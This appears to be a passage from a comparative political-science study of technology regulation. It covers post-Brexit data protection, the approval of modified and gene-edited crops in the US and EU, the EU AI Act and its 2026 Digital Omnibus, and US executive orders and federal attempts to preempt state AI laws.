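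Britain provides a rare test of whether a country will abandon data protection rules it has already adopted. After leaving the EU it was free to drop the GDPR, and in 2022 a minister promised to replace it with a British system. The government's bill was much more modest and lapsed before the 2024 election, and the next government's Act of 2025 amended the inherited rules without replacing them. Path dependence predicts this outcome. But British companies also wanted to keep receiving data from the EU, which allows data to flow freely only to countries whose protection it judges adequate. That pressure came from the size of the neighbouring market and would have existed even if Britain's data authority had been new.

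The adequacy requirement is also a rival explanation for why other countries, including Brazil, adopted European-style laws. Schwartz (2013), in *EU US Privacy Collision*, points out that Americans were important in the early international debates on privacy, yet the rest of the world followed the EU model. Their early role makes it hard to argue that Europeans simply cared about privacy first, but it doesn't show whether later adopters admired the European model or needed access to European data. The United States reduced the pressure from the adequacy requirement by negotiating arrangements such as Safe Harbor, which let companies promise to follow certain privacy principles while Congress left the law unchanged.

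Increasing returns are harder to show for the American path. In the five decades after 1974, Congress passed no general privacy law for companies. A House committee approved one in 2022 by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Companies had certainly adapted to the patchwork of existing laws, but so many people can stop a bill in Congress that these veto points alone could have prevented a general law.

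### Two ways to approve a modified crop

Scientists make a genetically modified crop by altering its DNA directly, often by adding a gene from another species. American officials at first treated this work as a distinct process, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued special guidelines for federally funded laboratories. But for commercial products, federal agencies used their existing laws under the Coordinated Framework, a 1986 White House policy. The Department of Agriculture handled risks to other plants, the Environmental Protection Agency handled pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration handled food. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) remarks that supporters of this policy had to present the technology as both familiar and revolutionary.

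Beginning with two directives in 1990, the EU treated genetic modification itself as a reason to require separate approval. Young (2011), in *Of Executive Preferences and Societal Constraints*, adds that the European procedure gave more scope to non-scientific considerations and had many more veto points. Under the rules of the 2000s, the EU's food-safety agency assessed a crop and the Commission decided whether to propose approval. National officials then voted on the proposal. If they did not approve it by a qualified majority (a kind of supermajority), it went to national ministers, who needed the same majority to approve or reject it. If the ministers were too divided to do either, the Commission had to approve the crop, despite the many earlier opportunities to object.

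From October 1998, however, the EU approved no new genetically modified crops. Food scandals had damaged public trust. The worst was over "mad cow" disease, which British government advisers had wrongly predicted would not spread from cattle to people. In June 1999 five member states announced a moratorium on new approvals until the EU had stronger rules. Six member states had also begun to ban varieties the EU had already approved.

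The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. American farm and biotechnology lobbies objected to the European system as a whole, but the US government challenged only the delays and the national bans. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the moratorium was an "undue delay" and that the member states had not based their bans on a risk assessment. The EU could comply without rewriting its legislation again. It had adopted the stronger rules in 2001 and 2003 and resumed approvals for food and animal feed in 2004. By the end of March 2010 it had approved 23 varieties for those uses. Growing the crops remained more contentious. Between 2005 and 2009 Hungary, France, Germany and Luxembourg banned the cultivation of one approved variety of maize.

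Young attributes this fairly cooperative outcome to the US administration and the Commission, each of which was closer to the other side's position than its domestic constituents were. He drew on more than twenty interviews with officials and lobbyists. On this account, institutions are only part of the explanation, because the legislation determined who had discretion but left them to decide how to use it. The EU resumed approvals after replacing its rules, but the Commission, which proposes approvals, also wanted them to go ahead.

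### Political culture or an early framework

Jasanoff explains the differences by political culture, meaning the systematic ways a community makes binding collective choices, including its unwritten habits of reasoning. In a 1995 chapter, *Product, process, or programme*, she argued that Americans saw biotechnology as a stream of products, the British as a novel process, and Germans as a programme that joined science and technology to the state. Her later comparison adds abortion, assisted reproduction and stem cells. She finds that Americans tend to try technologies in the market and leave complaints to the courts, while the British rely on expert bodies to judge individual cases and Germans prefer clear legal rules. Germany's 2004 law, for example, set up a national register of modified crops and made growers pay for contaminating a neighbour's field. In the same year, after a national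 debate, the British government approved one modified maize and refused two other crops.

Stem cell research is the main exception to this account. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, while Britain allowed researchers to use embryos up to about 14 days old. Jasanoff attributes Bush's policy to the need to hold his electoral coalition together. If that is right, electoral politics might also explain some of the cases that fit the account.

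*Controlling Controversial Science* (McManigal 2013) gives an institutional explanation for both technologies. It applies Pierson's criteria for increasing returns to four cases, using government archives and more than 40 interviews, and argues that an early regulatory framework changed which groups took part and what they wanted. Later officials then tended to be permissive.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
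|---|---|---|
| Modified crops | Framework from 1986, permissive policy | No comparable framework, restrictive policy |
| Embryonic stem cells | No comparable framework, restrictive policy | Framework from 1990, permissive policy |

This comparison is useful because each country is permissive about one technology and restrictive about the other. A general national attitude to risk cannot explain that pattern, but whether a country had an early framework for each technology can. However, there are only four cases, and a government that already favours a technology is more likely to build a framework for it. McManigal also has to explain why the EU's 1990 directives do not count as an early framework, since Britain was subject to them. He describes the European system as unfinished when the controversy began, but a sceptic could reply that the American framework looks complete mainly because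 it survived.

Pollack and Shaffer (2009), in *When Cooperation Fails*, likewise call crop regulation on both sides of the Atlantic entrenched and path-dependent. American farmers had come to depend on permissive rules. By 2000 they were planting almost three-quarters of the world's acreage of modified crops, so a strict new approval system would have been far more disruptive then than in 1986.

### Did the United States and Europe change places?

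In the 1980s the political scientist David Vogel argued that countries have distinct national styles of regulation, but he later concluded that the United States and Europe had switched roles. *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), which he summarised in The Regulatory Review, covers health, safety and environmental risks. Between 1960 and 1990, American rules on matters such as pesticides, car emissions and new drugs were usually stricter. After about 1990, European rules were more often stricter, for example on modified crops, beef hormones and industrial chemicals. Vogel objects to cultural explanations because something constant cannot explain a change. A tradition of European caution would not easily explain why American rules were usually stricter for three decades.

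Vogel attributes the shift to three causes, which mostly concern who held power and what voters feared. The European public became more alarmed about risks than the American public did. American politicians divided along party lines over regulation, while European conservatives often continued to support it. American officials increasingly demanded scientific proof of harm, while Europeans adopted the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act while the science is uncertain. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Vogel adds that Sweden, Finland and Austria, all environmentally minded countries, joined the EU in 1995, as Republicans took control of Congress.

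Jonathan Wiener, a law professor, and his co-authors doubt that there was much of a shift to explain. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, compiled a list of 2,878 risks and drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004 they gave a risk +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 for a tie or insufficient information. They found these patterns:

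| Relative strictness, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equal throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

Averaged over all the risks and years, the score did not differ significantly from zero. Even in 2004 Europe was ahead by less than 0.1 point. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, stress that only 5% of the sample shows Vogel's full reversal. That figure slightly understates the support for Vogel's account, since another 16 risks moved part of the way in the direction he describes. But 14 moved the other way, which the famous disputes over beef and maize alone would not suggest.

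The random sample is better than a set of prominent cases for judging average strictness, but it has weaknesses. The researchers scored rules as enacted, without checking enforcement, and weighted every risk equally. For 12 of the 33 ties, they had found no regulation on either side. The list also includes crime and war, whereas Vogel studied risks caused by business. Both findings could therefore be partly right, although Wiener rejects a general reversal even for environmental risks.

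Wiener and colleagues also dispute one of Vogel's causes. American presidents had required cost-benefit reviews of new rules at least a decade before 1990, so these reviews do not explain a change around that year well. Wiener and colleagues favor explanations specific to each risk, such as a particular crisis and the institutions that dealt with it.

Vogel and his critics agree that neither the United States nor Europe has a fixed attitude to risk, which weakens broad claims about national regulatory culture. Morag-Levine's *The History of Precaution* (2014) argues that they dismissed legal institutions too quickly because they measured only strictness. In the common-law tradition, judges ultimately decide whether a health risk justifies regulation, while continental European traditions leave more of that decision to administrators. This difference could last for centuries even as particular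 rules became stricter or looser. The defence is reasonable, but it supports only the narrower claim that legal tradition may explain who can regulate an uncertain risk, not whether they will do so.

### Gene editing and the reform of 2026

Newer gene-editing tools, such as CRISPR, can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the existing law on genetically modified organisms covered plants made with these tools. The EU did not change this until 17 June 2026, when it adopted Regulation 2026/1388, according to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026).

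The regulation divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, they will treat the plant like a conventional one. Plants with more extensive changes fall into category 2 and stay under the existing rules for modified organisms, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes the reform as a shift from judging plants by how breeders made them to judging them by their final genetic make-up. This approach is close to the American reasoning of 1986.

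The reversal is only partial, since legislators layered an easier procedure on top of the old law and left that law in place for crops with genes from other species. Parliament also insisted that category 1 exclude plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides. The EU still has no comparable route for edited farm animals or microorganisms, and the new rules will not apply until two years after they enter into force.

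Alternatives were open at the start, which is the first of the four checks. American officials had tried process-based guidelines before 1986, and the EU chose a separate approval system in 1990. The feedback is clearer in the United States, where farmers and companies invested heavily under the permissive rules. In Europe, much of the strictness after 1996 seems to have come from a reactive sequence, in which food scandals led to public distrust, a moratorium and then new legislation. The 2026 reform shows that reversal was possible but slow, since it came eight years after the court's ruling and 36 years after the first directives. The evidence of lock-in would be stronger if reformers had tried to repeal the whole law and failed, but many may have wanted only an exemption for edited plants.

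Commercial interests are a serious rival explanation. The United States had leading biotechnology companies and large farm exporters, which had good reason to want permissive rules regardless of which agencies already existed. European farmers had long asked for access to gene editing, and the Parliament's lead negotiator defended the reform on grounds of competitiveness and food security.

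## The European Union: an AI law built from product-safety law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a general AI statute, but most of its detailed duties follow a procedure that the EU already used for toys, lifts and medical devices. A company must document a high-risk AI system, check it against a list of requirements, declare that it complies and attach the CE mark before selling it. EU officials knew this procedure well, and it suited the EU's legal powers and small budget.

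### Powers, money and the CE mark

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. One of its broadest powers is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it replace differing national laws with common ones if the differences would obstruct trade in the single market. It has no equally broad power over fundamental rights. The Charter of Fundamental Rights restricts what EU laws may do but does not add to the subjects they may cover. The Court of Justice enforced the limits on the EU's powers in 2000, when it annulled a near-total ban on tobacco advertising because much of the ban did nothing to help trade between member states.

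The Commission therefore had to present an AI law as a market law, whatever its motives. Article 114 was the main legal basis of both the 2021 proposal and the final Act (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The Act also rests on Article 16, which covers personal data.

The EU's small budget also pushed it toward regulation. The budget is roughly 1% of its members' national income, while the members' own governments spend nearly half. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in the 1990s that this makes regulation the natural instrument for Brussels, since companies pay most of the cost of compliance and national authorities pay for most inspections. His argument explains why the EU regulates so much, but not why it chose to regulate AI or how strictly.

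The product-safety system dates from 1985. Before then, European governments tried to agree on the technical details of each product in the law, which could take many years. Under the "New Approach", the law sets only essential requirements, such as that a toy must not choke a child, and private standards organisations work out the details. Manufacturers do not have to follow these standards, but products that meet them are presumed lawful. Conformity assessment is the check that a product meets the requirements. Manufacturers do this themselves for many products, but riskier ones need an outside testing organisation, called a notified body. The CE mark is the manufacturer's statement that the check is complete.

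The Commission suggested conformity assessment for high-risk AI in its White Paper of February 2020. The White Paper drew over 1,200 responses, with wide support for risk-based regulation, according to *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, a University of Vienna master's thesis (Haziyev, 2025). An expert group had already written ethics guidelines without legal force. The Commission's proposed law of 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, set heavy requirements for high-risk systems, required some others to be transparent, and added no requirements for the rest.

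### A hiring tool goes on sale

Suppose a software company in Lyon wants to sell an engineering firm in Munich a program that ranks job applicants. The European Commission lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. The Act exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks, but never those that profile people, so the Lyon company cannot use this exemption.

Before selling the program, the company must set up a process for finding and reducing risks. It must examine its training data for bias, write a technical file, make the program keep logs, and design it so that a person can oversee and overrule it. It also needs a quality-management system covering its own work. Recruitment software needs no notified body, so the company then checks its own compliance, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark (in digital form) and registers the program in an EU database. After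 the sale, it must keep monitoring how the program performs and report serious incidents. A national market-surveillance authority can demand the file, order the program off the market and impose a fine.

The Munich firm has duties too. It must assign competent staff to oversee the program, and it must tell applicants and its workers' representatives that it is using the program. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the program's role in the decision. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and the firm will probably have to assess the risks to applicants' data before it starts using the program.

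| Step for the hiring tool | Who acts | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, technical file, quality system | Software company | Product law |
| Examining data for bias | Software company | Equality and data-protection law, written as a product requirement |
| Self-assessment, declaration, CE mark | Software company | Product law |
| Human oversight | Both | Largely data-protection law |
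| Notice and explanation | Employer | Data-protection and labour law |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Public employers, but not the Munich firm | Rights law, resembling the GDPR's assessments |
| Monitoring, incident reports, withdrawal | Software company and authority | Product law |

Gstrein and colleagues call the result a hybrid in which most provisions concern product safety, standards and consumer protection. Rights are more prominent in the list of banned practices. If the Lyon company wanted to read applicants' emotions from video interviews, documentation could not make this legal, because the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces.

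The product model fits a hiring tool imperfectly. A defective lift is dangerous in any building, but a ranking program may treat applicants fairly at one firm and unfairly at another whose past hiring was different. The person at risk is also the applicant rather than the buyer. Civil-society groups and some academics made similar complaints about the 2021 proposal, and the European Parliament tried to give rights more weight in 2023. It secured the impact assessment and some further bans, but the procedure for high-risk systems stayed much as the Commission had drafted it.

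In *The EU AI Act*, Kutscher (2025) describes the Act as entering a "regulatory space" that public and private actors already partly occupied, each with its own legal powers and other resources. For the hiring tool, these actors include data-protection authorities, labour inspectors, equality bodies and the standards organisations.

The standards organisations were the bottleneck. The Act's requirements are general, which fits the argument in *Pinning Down an Octopus* (Tomić and Štimac, 2025) that the EU's need for consensus tends to produce abstract definitions of a problem. Someone still has to decide details such as how much bias is too much. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025. The European Parliament's research service reports that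 the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the rest are still under development. By reusing the product-safety system, the EU did not have to invent a new one, but it made its timetable depend on committees it does not run.

### A chapter for models without a purpose

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission's proposal. The draft law classified systems by intended use, but a model that can write poems, code and legal letters has no single intended use. EU governments had already worked out some provisions on general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared, and included them in their negotiating position of December 2022. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and how to regulate general-purpose systems became one of the most contentious questions in the negotiations.

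Legislators kept the risk categories and added a chapter on general-purpose models. It requires every provider to document its model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Free and open models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a possible "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A new AI Office inside the Commission supervises the providers.

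This is an unusual form of layering, because the underlying rules were still a draft. Unlike product law, the new chapter requires no CE mark for models and places enforcement in Brussels instead of the national capitals. Yet the EU returned to familiar methods for the details. The Act provides for harmonised standards for models too, but the Commission has not yet requested any, so the Act points companies to a code of practice. Following the code does not give a company the legal presumption that following a harmonised standard would.

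### What France, Germany and Italy wanted

In November 2023, with the negotiations almost finished, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT. They proposed codes of conduct instead, under which companies would publish "model cards" describing what each model can do. Germany at first opposed penalties for breaking the codes.

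Haziyev connects this position to two companies. Mistral, a French start-up, opposed any rules for foundation models, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, argued publicly that the Act would hurt it. Aleph Alpha, then Germany's leading AI company, had close ties to German politicians. Both companies feared falling further behind their American and Chinese rivals. Centralised France and federal Germany have different regulatory traditions, but they took the same position when each had a promising AI company to protect, which is good evidence that business interests were a cause.

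The three governments got only part of what they wanted. National interests weakened the chapter, but it survived partly because of the EU's voting rules. The three countries contain almost half of the EU's population, but blocking a law in the Council, where governments vote, takes at least four countries. Parliament also had to agree, and it wanted binding rules. The Commission offered a compromise that kept two tiers of duties but lightened them. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session, and Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The final law gives codes of practice a role, as the three governments had wanted, but the duties behind the codes are binding, and the Commission can fine companies that ignore them.

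Haziyev also uses historical institutionalism to explain the differences between France and Germany. On this account, France treated AI as a matter of national strategy because it has a tradition of state-led industrial policy and a president who can set a single line. Germany was more cautious and more concerned with legal clarity because it has a tradition of rule-bound economic policy, a strong constitutional commitment to rights, and a federal system in which many ministries and regional governments must be consulted. The two countries disagreed most clearly over surveillance. In November 2022 a French representative insisted on keeping the exclusion of security and defence "at all costs", while Germany pressed for a strong ban on biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places. The Act excludes national security and restricts live facial recognition by police,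 with exceptions for serious crimes and missing people. Member states may adopt stricter rules.

The explanation is plausible, but the thesis cannot show that institutions caused the two countries' positions. Germany's demand for a ban came from a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats that took office in December 2021, and a different coalition under the same constitution might have wanted something else. France was preparing to host the 2024 Olympics and wanted surveillance technology for them. Haziyev relies on public statements, official documents, press reports and think-tank analyses, and acknowledges that much of the bargaining took place in private. The thesis also combines historical institutionalism with four other frameworks, including national types of capitalism and digital sovereignty. With that many frameworks and only two countries, at least one was likely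 to fit.

### Are rights the reason for the Act?

Many legal scholars describe EU technology law as driven by fundamental rights. The best-known version of this view is Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires* (2023), which contrasts a rights-driven EU with a market-driven United States and a state-driven China. Mei and Sag (2025) reject this view in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, arguing that the EU's laws use rights as a means of managing risk and keeping institutions stable. They attribute Europe's preference for stability and coherence to its long experience of conflict between neighbouring states, followed by economic integration. American law, in their account, grew out of a different history, with more trust in markets and less in central government. They support their argument by comparing EU and American rules on data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, employment and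 misinformation.

Mei and Sag conclude that if the AI Act reflects a particular European history rather than universal rights, its supporters have to show that it would work in other countries. A democracy could then decline to copy it without seeming to care less about rights. Mei and Sag do not claim that the American approach is better.

The hiring tool partly supports Mei and Sag's argument, since most of the steps it must go through resemble those for a toy. But the Act's form is weak evidence of legislators' motives, because the treaties left them little choice of form. Legislators who cared only about discrimination would still have had to write much of the Act as market rules. Mei and Sag's historical cause is also very broad. Almost any regulation manages risk, and a centuries-old preference for stability cannot easily explain why the EU acted in 2021, or why it banned some uses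 outright. Article 114 and the CE-mark system are narrower causes and explain more, since both long predate the Act. Mei and Sag's practical point holds either way, because a country without notified bodies, standards organisations and market-surveillance authorities would be copying only the Act's text.

Ronit Justo-Hanani's 2022 study of the politics of the reform has been cited for both market and rights explanations, which are hard to separate. Haziyev cites it for the economic explanation that policymakers expected AI to bring growth and jobs if they managed it well, so they had to change regulation as they promoted the technology. Mei and Sag list it among works that find a commitment to human-centred regulation, because it describes an EU policy of tightening control over AI to protect consumers and fundamental rights. The two descriptions are compatible because the Commission's stated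 reasoning was that people would use AI more if they trusted it, which makes protection a means to a larger market as well as an end in itself. The official documents can therefore contain evidence of both motives without showing which mattered more.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act before its main duties applied, according to HaystackID's *Parliament hits pause on high-risk AI rules and bans nudifier apps*. The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready. The Commission wanted the duties to start once the standards were available, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028 whether or not the standards were ready. Parliament preferred fixed dates and adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's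 *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Negotiators had hoped to finish in April but disagreed about Annex I, the Act's list of product-safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, so the share of voting members in favour fell from 89% in March to 65%. The Council approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

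| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

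Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that legislators added the last ban after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material and systems that foreseeably produce it because their providers failed to install reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. Under strict conditions, more companies may now use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias.

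Other changes loosened the law. Fewer product components count as safety components, and medium-sized companies get some of the relief that small ones already had. Since February 2025, companies had had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide to the changes, is therefore not quite right to conclude that nothing already in force was rolled back.

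Industrial machines had been subject to both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. In a small textual change, the Omnibus moved them to a part of Annex I where product law takes precedence, which *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* calls a move to a sectoral approach. The machinery law is supposed to take over corresponding AI requirements later. The much older product regime thus prevailed over the two-year-old AI Act where they overlapped. Machine builders had an obvious commercial reason to want this, but increasing returns would also predict it, because the builders had decades of experience with the older rules.

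### Did the path hold?

The structure of the Act survived. The risk categories, the earlier bans, the conformity assessment and the chapter on models all remain, and the European Parliament described the package as keeping the main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees that little changed, but regards this as a failure. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only delayed dealing with the problem. Her criticism is fairly good evidence that the law stayed largely intact, because she wanted deeper cuts and complains that they did not happen.

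But the AI Act's rules for hiring tools do not yet apply in 2026, so an applicant whom a program rejects that year has to rely on other law, such as the GDPR and equality law. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly, so a later start can leave more systems exempt. If legislators postpone the duties again in 2027, they could remove most of the Act's force while leaving its text almost intact. Csernatoni (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment six months before the Omnibus proposal, warned that the EU's turn towards deregulation could erode democratic oversight and the EU's credibility in setting norms.

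The reasons for the delay help to choose between these readings. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards, late national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected. Late standards are a convincing reason to postpone, since companies would otherwise have had to prove compliance without knowing how. They do not explain the weaker training duty or the machinery exemption, which look more like responses to complaints about cost. But the new dates are fixed, so the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished, unless legislators intervene again. So far the evidence favours the reading that the EU kept to its original path under pressure, though with delays of sixteen months for hiring tools and twelve for products.

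### The four checks on the AI Act

The EU had real choices about the scope and strictness of the AI Act, but much less choice about its form as a market law, which followed from decades-old limits in the treaties. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission compared a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, a general law for high-risk systems and a general law for all AI. It chose the general law for high-risk systems and added voluntary codes for the rest. France, Germany and Italy later proposed a serious alternative for regulating AI models. By Capoccia and Kelemen's standard, only the choices about scope and strictness could count as a critical juncture.

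The policy feedback also predates the AI Act. Since 1985, product-safety law has built up standards committees, testing companies, inspectors and compliance departments, all with skills they would like to use again. The AI Act itself shows little sign yet of producing similar feedback. Many national authorities were late in starting work, and complaints about compliance costs suggest that opposition grew with experience. The AI Office is the most likely source of future feedback, since it has gained powers and the Omnibus directs the Commission to give it enough permanent expert staff.

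The Omnibus was a weaker test of lock-in than it looks, because the high-risk duties had never applied. Dropping them would have wasted some preparation but disrupted few working arrangements. Legislators kept the Act anyway, which suggests that most of them still wanted it or that the Commission, which alone can propose EU laws, did not want to propose repealing its own statute, and neither is evidence of lock-in.

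Business interests are the strongest rival explanation. They account well for the 2023 joint paper and for much of the loosening in 2026. They may even help explain the strict parts, because the costliest duties for models fall mainly on American companies, and Haziyev finds that France and Germany were more willing to accept rules aimed at the largest foreign providers. But business interests do not explain why the EU regulates a hiring program through a declaration of conformity and a CE mark. A licensing agency or a right to sue could have protected applicants at least as well, but the EU's treaties and existing product law made the CE mark the easier choice.

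## The United States: state laws, executive orders and no general federal statute

Congress has passed narrow laws that touch on AI but has never passed a general AI statute. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. As of December 2026, most binding American rules written for AI are state laws, and federal policy consists largely of executive orders and voluntary agreements with companies. Older federal laws on matters such as fraud and job discrimination still apply to companies that use AI.

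### Why Congress passes so little

A member of Congress who wants a general AI law must first get a bill through committee. AI affects commerce, science, the courts, labour and defence, so several committees can claim part of the bill, and a chair who dislikes it can leave it off the agenda. In the House of Representatives, the majority's leaders then decide whether the full chamber votes on the bill. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster to block a final vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate, and neither party usually has 60 seats. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and if the president vetoes it, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override.

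Each of these stages is a veto point, and a bill must survive all of them. If, hypothetically, a bill had a 70% chance of surviving each of six stages (a House committee, the House floor, a Senate committee, the 60-vote threshold, agreement between the chambers and the president's decision), its chance of becoming law would be 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If each of the fifty states had the same 12% chance of passing an AI law in a given year, about six would pass one. Most states should do better than Congress, because one party often holds both chambers and the governorship, and few state legislatures have a filibuster.

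States can legislate on most subjects until a federal law preempts theirs. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, and courts can also find a state law preempted because it conflicts with a federal one, even if the federal law does not mention preemption.

An executive order needs only the president's signature, but it has to rely on powers that Congress has already granted, and the next president can revoke it the same way. Presidents can also direct many existing agencies, each with its own sector. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI, the highway safety agency handles driverless cars, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues deceptive business practices. These agencies make a general statute less urgent, and a new AI regulator would have to take over some of their work.

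### From Biden's order to the accord

In October 2023 President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which applied mainly to government agencies. But Biden also used the order to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, and require companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

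Seventeen months later, Trump signed his own order setting up a voluntary government review of advanced models before their release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that he had shelved an earlier version less than two weeks before, and that senior aides then persuaded him the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. The earlier version would have given the government access to models 90 days before release, and the final one reduced this to 30. Biden's reporting duty was mandatory, so PPC Land overstates the similarity when it describes Trump's order as completing a full circle.

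The government's testing staff survived the change of president better than Biden's order did. Biden's administration set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, and Trump's renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models for the centre to evaluate, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. This is slight evidence of feedback, since the new administration evidently found the existing expertise useful. But the centre is small, and Trump never seriously tried to close it, so we don't know how hard that would be.

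The White House accord of September 2026 continued the voluntary approach. Basu presents it as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures at AI companies. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the accord only "a start". A White House task force adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

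The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the deadlines that the task force and the accord's six signatories agreed on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. A company that misses these dates risks embarrassment but not a fine, because the accord is not binding.

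### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. But such a bill's provisions must affect federal spending or revenue, so Republican senators rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband funding. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a softer five-year version and then abandoned it. Her state had recently passed a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

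The ban had more support than the vote suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. By that November, Republicans were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but the final text left it out.

Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list objectionable laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the White House promised to spare laws against fraud and those protecting consumers and children. Alan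 Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He was right that the order could not invalidate a state law by itself, only make a state more likely to face a lawsuit or lose money.

The threat does not seem to have deterred many legislators. According to ABC News, states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans. In mid-June, ABC found no sign that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld funds. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) mentions separate suits by the Justice Department and xAI over Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's account is more specific and probably right, but no court had ruled on either suit when Colorado rewrote the law in May.

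The FTC has offered another legal argument against state AI laws. On 1 July 2026 its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Congress has written no such scheme for AI, so the argument depends on the FTC's older power over deceptive practices. EPIC disputes that the FTC can preempt state law at all. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

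### The search for a federal bill

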